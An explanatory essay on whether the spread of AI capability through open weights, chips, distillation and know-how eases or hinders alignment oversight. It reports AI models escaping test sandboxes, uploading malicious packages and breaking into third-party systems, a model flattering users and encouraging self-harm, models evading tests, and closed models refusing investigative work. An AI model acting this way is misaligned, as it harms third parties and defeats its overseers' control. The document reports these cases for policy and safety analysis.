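# Does spreading AI capability make alignment oversight easier or harder?

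## What overseeing AI involves and how AI capability spreads

Overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) means keeping track of which AI systems exist, examining how they behave, correcting or stopping them when they go wrong, and holding the people who do this work accountable. A few companies train the most capable systems, but the ability to build and run such systems spreads because developers publish models for anyone to download, chip makers sell hardware, companies sell access by subscription, and researchers carry methods between laboratories. Since the mid-2010s, people worried about AI safety have disagreed over whether this spread helps or hinders oversight. Some prefer to have few developers because they are easier to inspect and restrain, while others prefer many because a few powerful developers are hard for anyone else to check.

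### Alignment and misuse

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, even when no one is checking. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition that includes human values and norms, and they point out that the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, a community or society as a whole. The narrower definition doesn't require the developers' and users' intentions to be good, so a well-aligned model can still do a great deal of damage for a criminal. This is misuse, which means harm done by a person who uses an AI system for a bad purpose.

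In September 2026, the American company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models, including a clear case of misalignment. One model, Claude Mythos 5, was working on a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a practice machine. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model registered an account on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. Nobody had intended an attack on the public internet. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, but when researchers re-ran it with clearer signs that the internet was real, it mostly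 continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case of misuse in which a China-based app studio used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas held conversations with at least 25,000 people. Claude did what its operator asked. The fraud was not visible in any single conversation, because each looked like ordinary role-play. Anthropic ended Claude's part in the scheme by banning accounts.

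Overseers therefore have to watch users to catch misuse and the model itself to catch misalignment. Evidence about one danger is of little use in assessing the other. For instance, testing how easily a stranger can remove a model's refusals is little help in predicting how the model would behave on a long task for an honest customer.

### Weights, safeguards and distillation

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that a developer's computers adjust during training. Whoever has the weights can run the model and change it. Producing the weights of a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, but copying them costs almost nothing. Training and running models both take computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

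An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through its own service. Most open-weight models are not fully open source because their developers withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can study the finished model but cannot retrace how it was made.

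Safeguards are measures against harmful use or behaviour. Some, such as trained refusals, are part of the model's weights. Others, such as request filters, monitoring and account bans, run on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Removing trained refusals takes a little more work, usually fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data. Most fine-tuning has harmless aims, such as teaching a model a neglected language or the conventions of medical notes. It can still weaken safety training unintentionally, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

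Capability can also spread from a closed model whose weights remain private. In distillation, a developer collects the answers of a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate them, which costs far less than developing the same ability from scratch. Developers routinely and legitimately distill their own models, but they can also distill a competitor's. For example, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who used thousands of fraudulent accounts. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a student trained this way.

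### The four tasks of oversight

*Knowing which systems exist* requires an inventory of models, the versions in use and who runs them. A company can compile one for its own models, but a government needs either disclosure from the company or an outward sign, such as a large purchase of chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that sharing sites such as Hugging Face publicly list a significant portion of open-weight models and their fine-tuned descendants, which is more than closed developers usually offer. Copies that people alter and run privately are not listed anywhere.

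*Examining a system* is hard, even for its owner. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' test runs and reported three incidents in July 2026. It later found that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and expanded the search to roughly 481 million. Its initial assessment of the events was also too lenient. In July, the company described them as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had referred to a simulation in their reasoning. It revised this view after re-running the models from chosen points with altered evidence and studying their internal activity. To repeat this work, an examiner needs records of what the model did, the means to re-run it, and, for the internal activity, the weights.

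*Correcting or stopping a system* requires control over every running copy and a repair that works. The repair can fail even when every copy is under control. In a simulated version of the PyPI episode, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is an improvement but still a high rate for severe harm.

*Holding the overseers to account* means that someone can check the companies or governments that oversee AI. That person needs information the overseer has not filtered, freedom to publish, and some leverage, such as a court, a regulator or customers who can go elsewhere. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of the four incidents, with access to transcripts and to staff whom the company permitted to share confidential information. This access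 is meaningful, but it depends on the company's agreement.

### Four routes of spread

Publishing a model's weights is the one irreversible way to spread AI capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists what a developer of a closed model can do once the model is in use: detect misuse, update safeguards, control who has access, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses all four abilities.

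Paid access is the easiest route to close. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Customers keep whatever they distilled from a model before access closed. A developer can also open access gradually through a restricted release, which gives a model only to chosen users, usually so that defenders can prepare.

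Chips fall in between. A government can block further shipments, and this is somewhat effective because chips are physical objects that few firms can make. But chips already delivered keep working for their owners.

Know-how spreads through papers, through people who change jobs, and through capacity-building programmes, which give more countries or organisations the chips, skills or institutions to use, build or check AI. It cannot be taken back from people who have learned it, but it spreads more slowly than a file and does not come with a model's weights. CSET notes that a company can publish a model and still keep much of the expertise that went into it.

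### One model, three releases

Suppose a company has trained a capable model and can keep it for internal use, sell it as a service, or publish its weights. Who can oversee the model depends on which option the company chooses, even though the model is the same in all three cases.

| Task | Kept inside the company | Sold as a service | Released for download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know it exists | The company, and anyone it tells | Everyone knows of the model; the company can also see how customers use it | Everyone knows of the original; nobody has a full list of copies and altered versions |
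| Examine it | The company, and outsiders it invites | The company in full; customers and researchers through the requests they send | Anyone with enough hardware, though usually without the training data or records of use |
| Correct or stop it | The company, or a government acting through it | The company, for all users at once, or a government acting through it | Each holder, for its own copies |
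| Hold the overseers to account | Staff, and authorities with power to demand information | The same people, plus customers and researchers who can test public claims | Anyone can test the developer's claims on the weights; whoever runs a harmful copy may be impossible to find |

The first column describes what is hardest for outsiders to see. In one of the four incidents, an internal Anthropic research model about as capable as Mythos 5 broke into accounts belonging to unrelated third parties. No outside researcher could have tested that model beforehand, and the public account of what it did comes from Anthropic.

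*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives two OpenAI cases that illustrate the other two columns. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model it sold as a service. Outside evaluators examined the new version and found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI corrected this for everyone at once by going back to the previous version. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If the same fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have issued a corrected version and hoped that people would switch. Hugging Face could have deleted the file, which would have put off casual users, but existing copies would have kept running.

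The open-weight models in the third column also help examiners, who can look inside the model, retrain it to see what surfaces, and rely on it staying the same from month to month. But "anyone" overstates how many people can use the largest ones. Tse and colleagues note that these take substantial compute and expertise to run and fine-tune, which reduces the number of potential abusers. It must also reduce the number of volunteer inspectors. These limits apply less to smaller models, some of which run on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

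A company can move from left to right across the table at any time, but it cannot move back from the last column. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, announced its Kimi K3 model in mid-July 2026 and, The Decoder reported, later published the weights.

### The security argument and the legitimacy argument

The security argument for keeping capability in few hands is that it preserves control. While only a few organisations can train the most powerful models, inspectors have few sites to visit and governments have few developers to regulate. If a model turns out to deceive its users or attack systems it should leave alone, its developer can repair or withdraw it everywhere. Publishing the model's weights gives up that control, and developers decide to publish based on tests that may have missed the fault, as Anthropic's tests did with Mythos 5. After that, one reckless holder among thousands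 is enough to cause harm, and each additional developer near the frontier is another place where training can go wrong. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions of risk can compound into a large total, which weakens the common defence that a release has low marginal risk, meaning that it adds little to what people could already do with existing tools. Even a modest capability lag, the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, gives defenders time to prepare. AISI put this lag at four to seven months for hacking ability. Excessive caution is also easier to correct than excessive openness, because a company can publish a withheld model later but cannot recall a published one.

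The legitimacy and resilience argument starts from the need for someone to oversee the developer. A closed developer chooses what outsiders see, evaluates its own work, and profits when the results are good. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that if a few such firms dominate, power becomes overconcentrated and the firms may capture their own regulators. A July 2026 open letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies, quoted in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), made a related case that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Independent examiners with different interests and methods will catch faults that one firm's staff all miss. Wide access also means that no single breach, bad decision or government order can disable every system. When two OpenAI models escaped a test environment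 in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems, the closed models that Hugging Face first tried refused much of the investigative work. It made progress with a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Concentration protects people only while those in charge stay competent, honest and secure against theft, and the public needs some way to tell whether they are.

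The security and legitimacy arguments conflict less often than their advocates suppose, because they mostly concern different tasks among the four. The security argument is mostly about correcting and stopping AI systems and knowing where the dangerous ones are, while the legitimacy argument is mostly about examining systems and holding overseers to account. Both can be partly right, because publishing a model's weights can make it easier to examine and impossible to recall. They do conflict when outsiders discover a serious flaw in a model that nobody can withdraw, or when a company can withdraw a flawed model but nobody outside can tell that it should.

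It is less clear how much this bears on alignment in particular. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, out of their framework's list of risks from open release because they see no substantial evidence that release makes it worse. They would add it if such evidence appeared. The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because most research on open release has measured misuse, and Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, publishes its own models' weights.

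## 2015 to 2019: the first arguments over sharing AI

### OpenAI's founding argument and an early reply

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. It promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code (OpenAI, 2015). The founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the press release that Conn (2015) copied in *OpenAI Announced* the same day. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words. The sentence on OpenAI's website now lacks "safely".

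OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained their reasons for sharing AI in a 2015 interview. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted and attacked their reasoning within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). Musk thought that many AIs would probably be better than a few. Asked whether sharing AI would also empower a villain, Altman answered that most people are good and that their many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counter a single, far more powerful AI if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands. Their argument mostly concerned misuse and concentrated power. It touched on misalignment only in the possibility of an AI going wrong, and Altman assumed that the other AIs would still be on people's side.

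Alexander thought this was the weak point in the founders' argument, because they kept discussing who would use a superhuman AI as if using it were easy. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests is quicker. The careful side can hope to win only if the best researchers join it and get well ahead, and it loses that lead if it publishes its work. The most careless person able to run the published design then determines how fast everyone moves.

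Alexander's argument depends on AI being hard to control and on a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump from animal-level to superhuman ability. He agreed that OpenAI's plan makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy. Progress since 2015 has been fast, but it has come through a long series of intermediate models, which is closer to the slow case than to a hard takeoff. Control has turned out to be hard, as Anthropic's four incidents in 2026 illustrate. Alexander was also quick to dismiss the danger that most worried OpenAI's founders. He expected competitors and governments to restrain a company that became too powerful, which assumes they can see what it has built. Hibbard (2016) answered him on this point in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* and called for public opposition to large, secret AI projects.

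On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, sent Musk the blog post and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from court records. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, privately told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that sharing all the science was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup", and OpenAI (2024) published that reply when he sued the company.

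### Bostrom on the short and the long term

Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose work Alexander drew on, gave the question its first thorough treatment in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He used "openness" mostly to mean the prompt release of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He thought more openness was good in the short term, because software and ideas cost almost nothing to copy and publishing them lets more people use them. The long-term effect is harder to predict, since a company that cannot profit from its discoveries may invest less in making them. Bostrom guessed that a developer who chose to be more open would still speed up progress somewhat, and that faster progress would do more good than harm.

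He considered two long-term problems. The control problem, another name for alignment, is how to design advanced AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people who have such AI use it for the common good.

Bostrom's main worry about control was racing. Laboratories that all have the same algorithms can differ only in computing power and data, so they run closer together, and a developer with a small lead cannot pause without losing it. In his example, engineers can build a necessary safety mechanism only after the rest of the system works, and this takes six months. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and still finish first, but one with three months' lead must skip it or fall behind someone less careful. A safety measure that makes an AI run a hundred times slower creates the same problem. Bostrom's six months were hypothetical,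 but Britain's AI Security Institute later found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. With that lag, a leading developer that needed six months for safety work would have at most a month to spare, even if it had no closed rivals.

Bostrom also thought openness would help with controlling AI. Developers get constant feedback on how capable their system is but much less on how safe it is, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Outsiders who don't share their hopes are therefore especially useful for safety work.

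Bostrom was less persuaded by Altman's picture of many AIs holding one another in check. If different laboratories build AIs from the same published code, the AIs may all contain "the same control flaw", and openness would then add more systems but not independent ones. A balance of power among AIs also might not benefit people. Bostrom pointed out that competition among modern humans did little to help the other hominid species that lived alongside them.

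On the political problem, openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, as OpenAI hoped at its founding. It also makes global coordination harder, because more parties have to agree. Bostrom judged these effects mainly by how they change the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, and by that measure he considered closer competition harmful overall. He acknowledged that a reader who cares more about people alive today could reasonably reach a different conclusion, since faster progress and wider sharing would benefit those people most.

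He recommended partial openness, in which developers share their safety techniques and let outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise their plans, without necessarily publishing the technical details. He also considered starting open and closing later, much as Sutskever had proposed. Sharing gives up little while advanced AI is far off, because early discoveries will have spread anyway by the time they matter. But if a developer can stop sharing at the critical moment, its promise to share is not credible.

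### The unilateralist's curse

Alexander's point about the most careless person has a mathematical counterpart in which nobody needs to be careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered groups in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody. Each member means well and acts if she judges the step to be good. If the step is harmful, one member's misjudgement is enough to cause the harm, and a larger group is more likely to contain someone who misjudges it. Until the late 1970s, for example, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed secrecy shielded nuclear policy from public scrutiny.

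If each of n actors has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, the chance of at least one harmful release is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, that chance is 4.9% with five actors and 63% with a hundred. Individual errors may be much more common than 1%. Bostrom and colleagues model each actor's estimate of a step's value as the true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, each actor has about a 16% chance of thinking the step beneficial, and the chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead is about half.

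Supporters of wide access can use the same formula. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of spotting a flaw in a model, the chance that at least one spots it is 41% with five reviewers and 99.5% with fifty. On these figures, publishing a model looks like an excellent way to find its flaws.

However, the formula holds only if the reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose that half of all flaws are undetectable with current methods, and that each reviewer has a 20% chance of spotting any of the others. Each reviewer still finds 10% of flaws on average, but five together now find 34%, and fifty find 50%, the most that any number of reviewers could find. This problem is especially serious for alignment, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will get past every reviewer who relies on tests. Developers can share blind spots too. If a hundred of them trusted the same faulty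 safety test, the chance of a harmful release would be lower than 63%, but harmful releases would tend to come from many developers at once.

A single actor can release a model's weights, and the release can't be undone. If even one reviewer then finds a flaw, fixing it requires the cooperation of everyone who runs a copy. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o from all users in 2025 only because it had not released the weights.

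More people can review a model without more people being able to release it. A developer that invites fifty outsiders to examine a closed model gets most of the scrutiny that open release would bring and can still withdraw the model. This is roughly the partial openness that Bostrom favoured. But a developer that chooses its own reviewers is likely to choose people who share its views or who can't publish what they find.

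As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should act alone less readily than their own judgement suggests. They can pool their information, hold a vote, or raise the bar for acting. In one example, actors expect a step to be neutral on average. If there are two actors, each should act only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero; if there are four, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. The curse also applies to vetoes. If any of five regulators can block a beneficial release, and each has a 10% chance of doing so by mistake, the chance of a mistaken block is 41%.

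Bostrom and colleagues doubted that history supports their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against leaking them. A later essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, made this concession its main objection. Outsiders hold AI companies to account partly through employees who expose what the companies hide, and a vote among insiders would usually silence those employees. Bostrom and colleagues suggested including outsiders in the imagined vote, which might have allowed Ellsberg's leak but does not settle whose votes should count.

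Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the mathematics of the curse but argued that institutions usually catch individual mistakes. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because years of trials will follow. The curse is most dangerous for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and Armstrong placed future AI in all three groups. On this view, the danger of a release depends on the safeguards that could still prevent harm, and a published model has fewer of them than a new drug.

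### Racing to the precipice

Bostrom's argument about racing rests partly on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

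A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to it, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The reduction also adds danger, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain and loss are equal, at s = μ/(en), or stay at complete safety if that figure is above 1. Safety falls as the number of teams grows, because each team's precautions are less likely to matter while a small advantage in speed is worth as much as before.

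Putting e = 1 and μ = 2 into the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, information about rivals raises the risk because it helps teams judge when to gamble on safety. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay in front. This complicates oversight, which has to start by finding out which systems exist. But the harm comes from rivals learning about one another, and an inspector can learn what a company has built without telling its competitors, whereas publishing an AI system reveals it to everyone.

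Extra teams can reduce the risk when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom beats four others. Halving the enmity between teams also cuts the risk for five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, so sharing may both add competitors and reduce the enmity between them. The model doesn't show which effect is larger. It also assumes that the first AI decides everything and that precautions always reduce speed, and both assumptions raise its estimate of the risk.

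Evidence on how people behave in such races is thin. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up participants who chose in each round between safe development, worth one step, and unsafe development, worth one and a half steps and a larger payoff. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. In a further analysis of 338 participants, players chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it when they were behind, though this result was statistically fragile. The players' responses to their rivals' choices are at least consistent with the finding about information. Every race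 had two players, so the experiment did not test whether more developers make a race more dangerous.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which still draws on the 2013 model, warns that a race is also likely to promote secrecy and so make public debate about the risks harder.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tested some of these ideas in practice in February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 and withheld the full version. The main fear was that people would use it to mass-produce convincing fake news. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction among academic language researchers, who said the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. Others thought withholding it was a smart precaution, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has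 released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a version of 124 million parameters, or individual weights. By August it had released a version with 774 million, and in its six-month follow-up it said it might stop there if partners' research or malicious use gave it reason to. It released the full version, with 1.5 billion, on November 5. In the announcement, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It added that it could not be aware of every threat and that determined people could build such a model themselves. Although others had released larger language models since August, OpenAI said it kept to its schedule to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

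GPT-2 may never have been dangerous, or its nine-month staged release may have given people time to prepare. No comparable model was released all at once, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The trial did show that one developer's restraint achieves little once others can do the same work. OpenAI also found that detectors of machine-written text became more accurate when trained on the output of larger models, which gave an oversight argument for publishing. All of this concerns misuse. GPT-2 only wrote text, and nobody was testing whether it would pursue aims of its own.

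### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered an extreme case of the argument about many actors. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as a nuclear weapon that anyone could make at home from simple materials.

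Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He meant a world in which states cannot reliably prevent crimes, no authority can solve global problems over the objections of individual states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use even a ruinous weapon. By the formula for the unilateralist's curse, if a million people have the means and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using them, the chance of catastrophe is 63%. Bostrom had similarly argued in 2017 that a cheap engineered microbe with no affordable defence would become harder to contain with each additional group able to make it.

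The remedies he considered include much stronger global governance and policing that can stop almost anyone from causing mass destruction. To illustrate such policing, he described a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officials intervene within minutes. He didn't recommend building it, and he acknowledged that it could entrench a tyranny. Critics object that it would certainly be intrusive, to guard against a black ball that is only conjectured. A government that can watch everyone can also find and silence the people who would hold it to account, so nobody could correct it if it became dangerous itself.

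AI is a black ball only if one person's misuse, or one misaligned copy, could do damage that everyone else's AI could not contain. In 2015 Altman had assumed that other people's AI would contain it, and Bostrom doubted this, but neither had much evidence. Even if Bostrom was right, overseers could monitor data centres instead of every person, as long as building dangerous AI takes large amounts of computing power. That may not be enough once someone publishes a dangerous model's weights.

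## 2022 to 2026: chip export controls and computing power as a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues in detail for overseeing AI through data centres and the chips inside them. AI developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but chips are easier to control because somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power them.

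### Why compute looked controllable

Sastry and colleagues gave four reasons to think that governments could control compute. It is *detectable*, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place, and a great deal of electricity. It is *excludable*, because a seller can refuse to deliver a chip. It is *quantifiable*, because chips can be counted and their performance measured. Its supply chain is *concentrated*, with a handful of companies dominating chip design, fabrication and the machines that print the circuits, so a government needs the cooperation of only a few firms.

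Compute is also *quantifiable*. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts now use as a standard unit, performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. Ten thousand of them running at 40% of full speed for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. A regulator can check a number like this against electricity bills and purchase records without understanding the model.

A government could use these properties to see what developers are doing, to influence who gets compute, and to enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues discussed an international register of chips, reports from cloud companies about large training runs, and hardware that blocks a risky run until several parties approve it. They disagreed among themselves about which of these would be desirable. They also warned that these measures could leak commercial secrets, invade privacy and concentrate power, and that better algorithms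 would gradually weaken them.

A government can use compute to monitor what AI developers do, to decide who gets chips, or both. The United States has mostly used chips to decide who can train large models, and has done much less to find out what people train on them.

### The American rules

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began requiring licences to ship the most powerful AI chips to China. Whether a chip needed a licence depended partly on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that exchanged data more slowly, and sold it in China until BIS extended the rule to cover it in October 2023.

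In its last days, the Biden administration extended the licensing system to the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 18 close allies could buy advanced chips without restriction, while "countries of concern", including China, remained barred from buying them. In most other countries, buyers shared a cap of about 50,000 advanced chips per country, which doubled if their government signed a security agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. A company that met American security standards could separately buy up to 320,000 chips over two years.

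The rule also restricted who could receive the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it did not restrict publishing weights. An American company would have needed a licence to send such a model privately to an untrusted firm, but could have published the same file for everyone, including that firm. Yet a faulty model would be harder to withdraw after publication than after a private transfer, because a licensed recipient can be made to delete its copy.

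BIS justified its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) almost entirely as a way to prevent misuse. The opening lists military applications, weapons of mass destruction, hacking and mass surveillance, and barely addresses whether a model pursues what its developers intend.

The caps never took effect. The Trump administration announced the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). One reason it gave, quoted by the research company Kharon, was that the rule would harm relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS told officials not to enforce the rule but left the text in force for another 18 months.

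The United States then loosened its policy on direct sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an upgraded H100. Under BIS's rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15, the bureau reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. Unit sales of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half its unit sales for use in the United States. The seller must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, the buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test how fast sample chips are. None of these conditions requires testing the models that the buyer trains.

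The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, which would give Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture that year. The H200 dates from 2024 but is still useful for training leading models. The institute found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips from the same Hopper generation. Sales were smaller than the rule allowed. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in its third quarter and has since stopped shipping them.

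Chinese companies can also use chips outside China. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that by June 2026 American officials feared overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms had bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A rule that took effect on November 19 addresses a related gap that lets Chinese companies rent the chips remotely. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to align remote access with the limits on physical shipments.

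According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule requires an exporter to obtain a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to obtain a licence. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points on an official scale that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the speeds in the earlier example, 760 chips would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS considers them likely routes for diversion, but it exempts American-owned buyers there.

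The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on closed weights. The United States now regulates chips in detail but has no general licensing rule for model weights, though a direct order in June covered two of Anthropic's models.

### Smuggling and China's share of compute

Smugglers have brought large numbers of chips into China despite the controls. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that they brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, each equal in computing power to one H100 chip. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in the country. Epoch found evidence of nearly 300,000 in indictments and press investigations alone, and put this at about a quarter of what China had obtained legally or made itself. That implies a legal and domestic total of roughly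 1.2 million, so smuggled chips would make up between a fifth and more than half of China's compute across Epoch's range.

Other evidence suggests smuggling on a large scale. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers described a total stock of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, although CNAS warned that the figures were patchy and probably unreliable. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared customs records and found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

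ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total compute at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by adding up shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and Western cloud services. A colleague of the writer estimated demand from Chinese workloads and arrived at 2.8 million. The two had not shared their numbers beforehand, but the writer acknowledged that both could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

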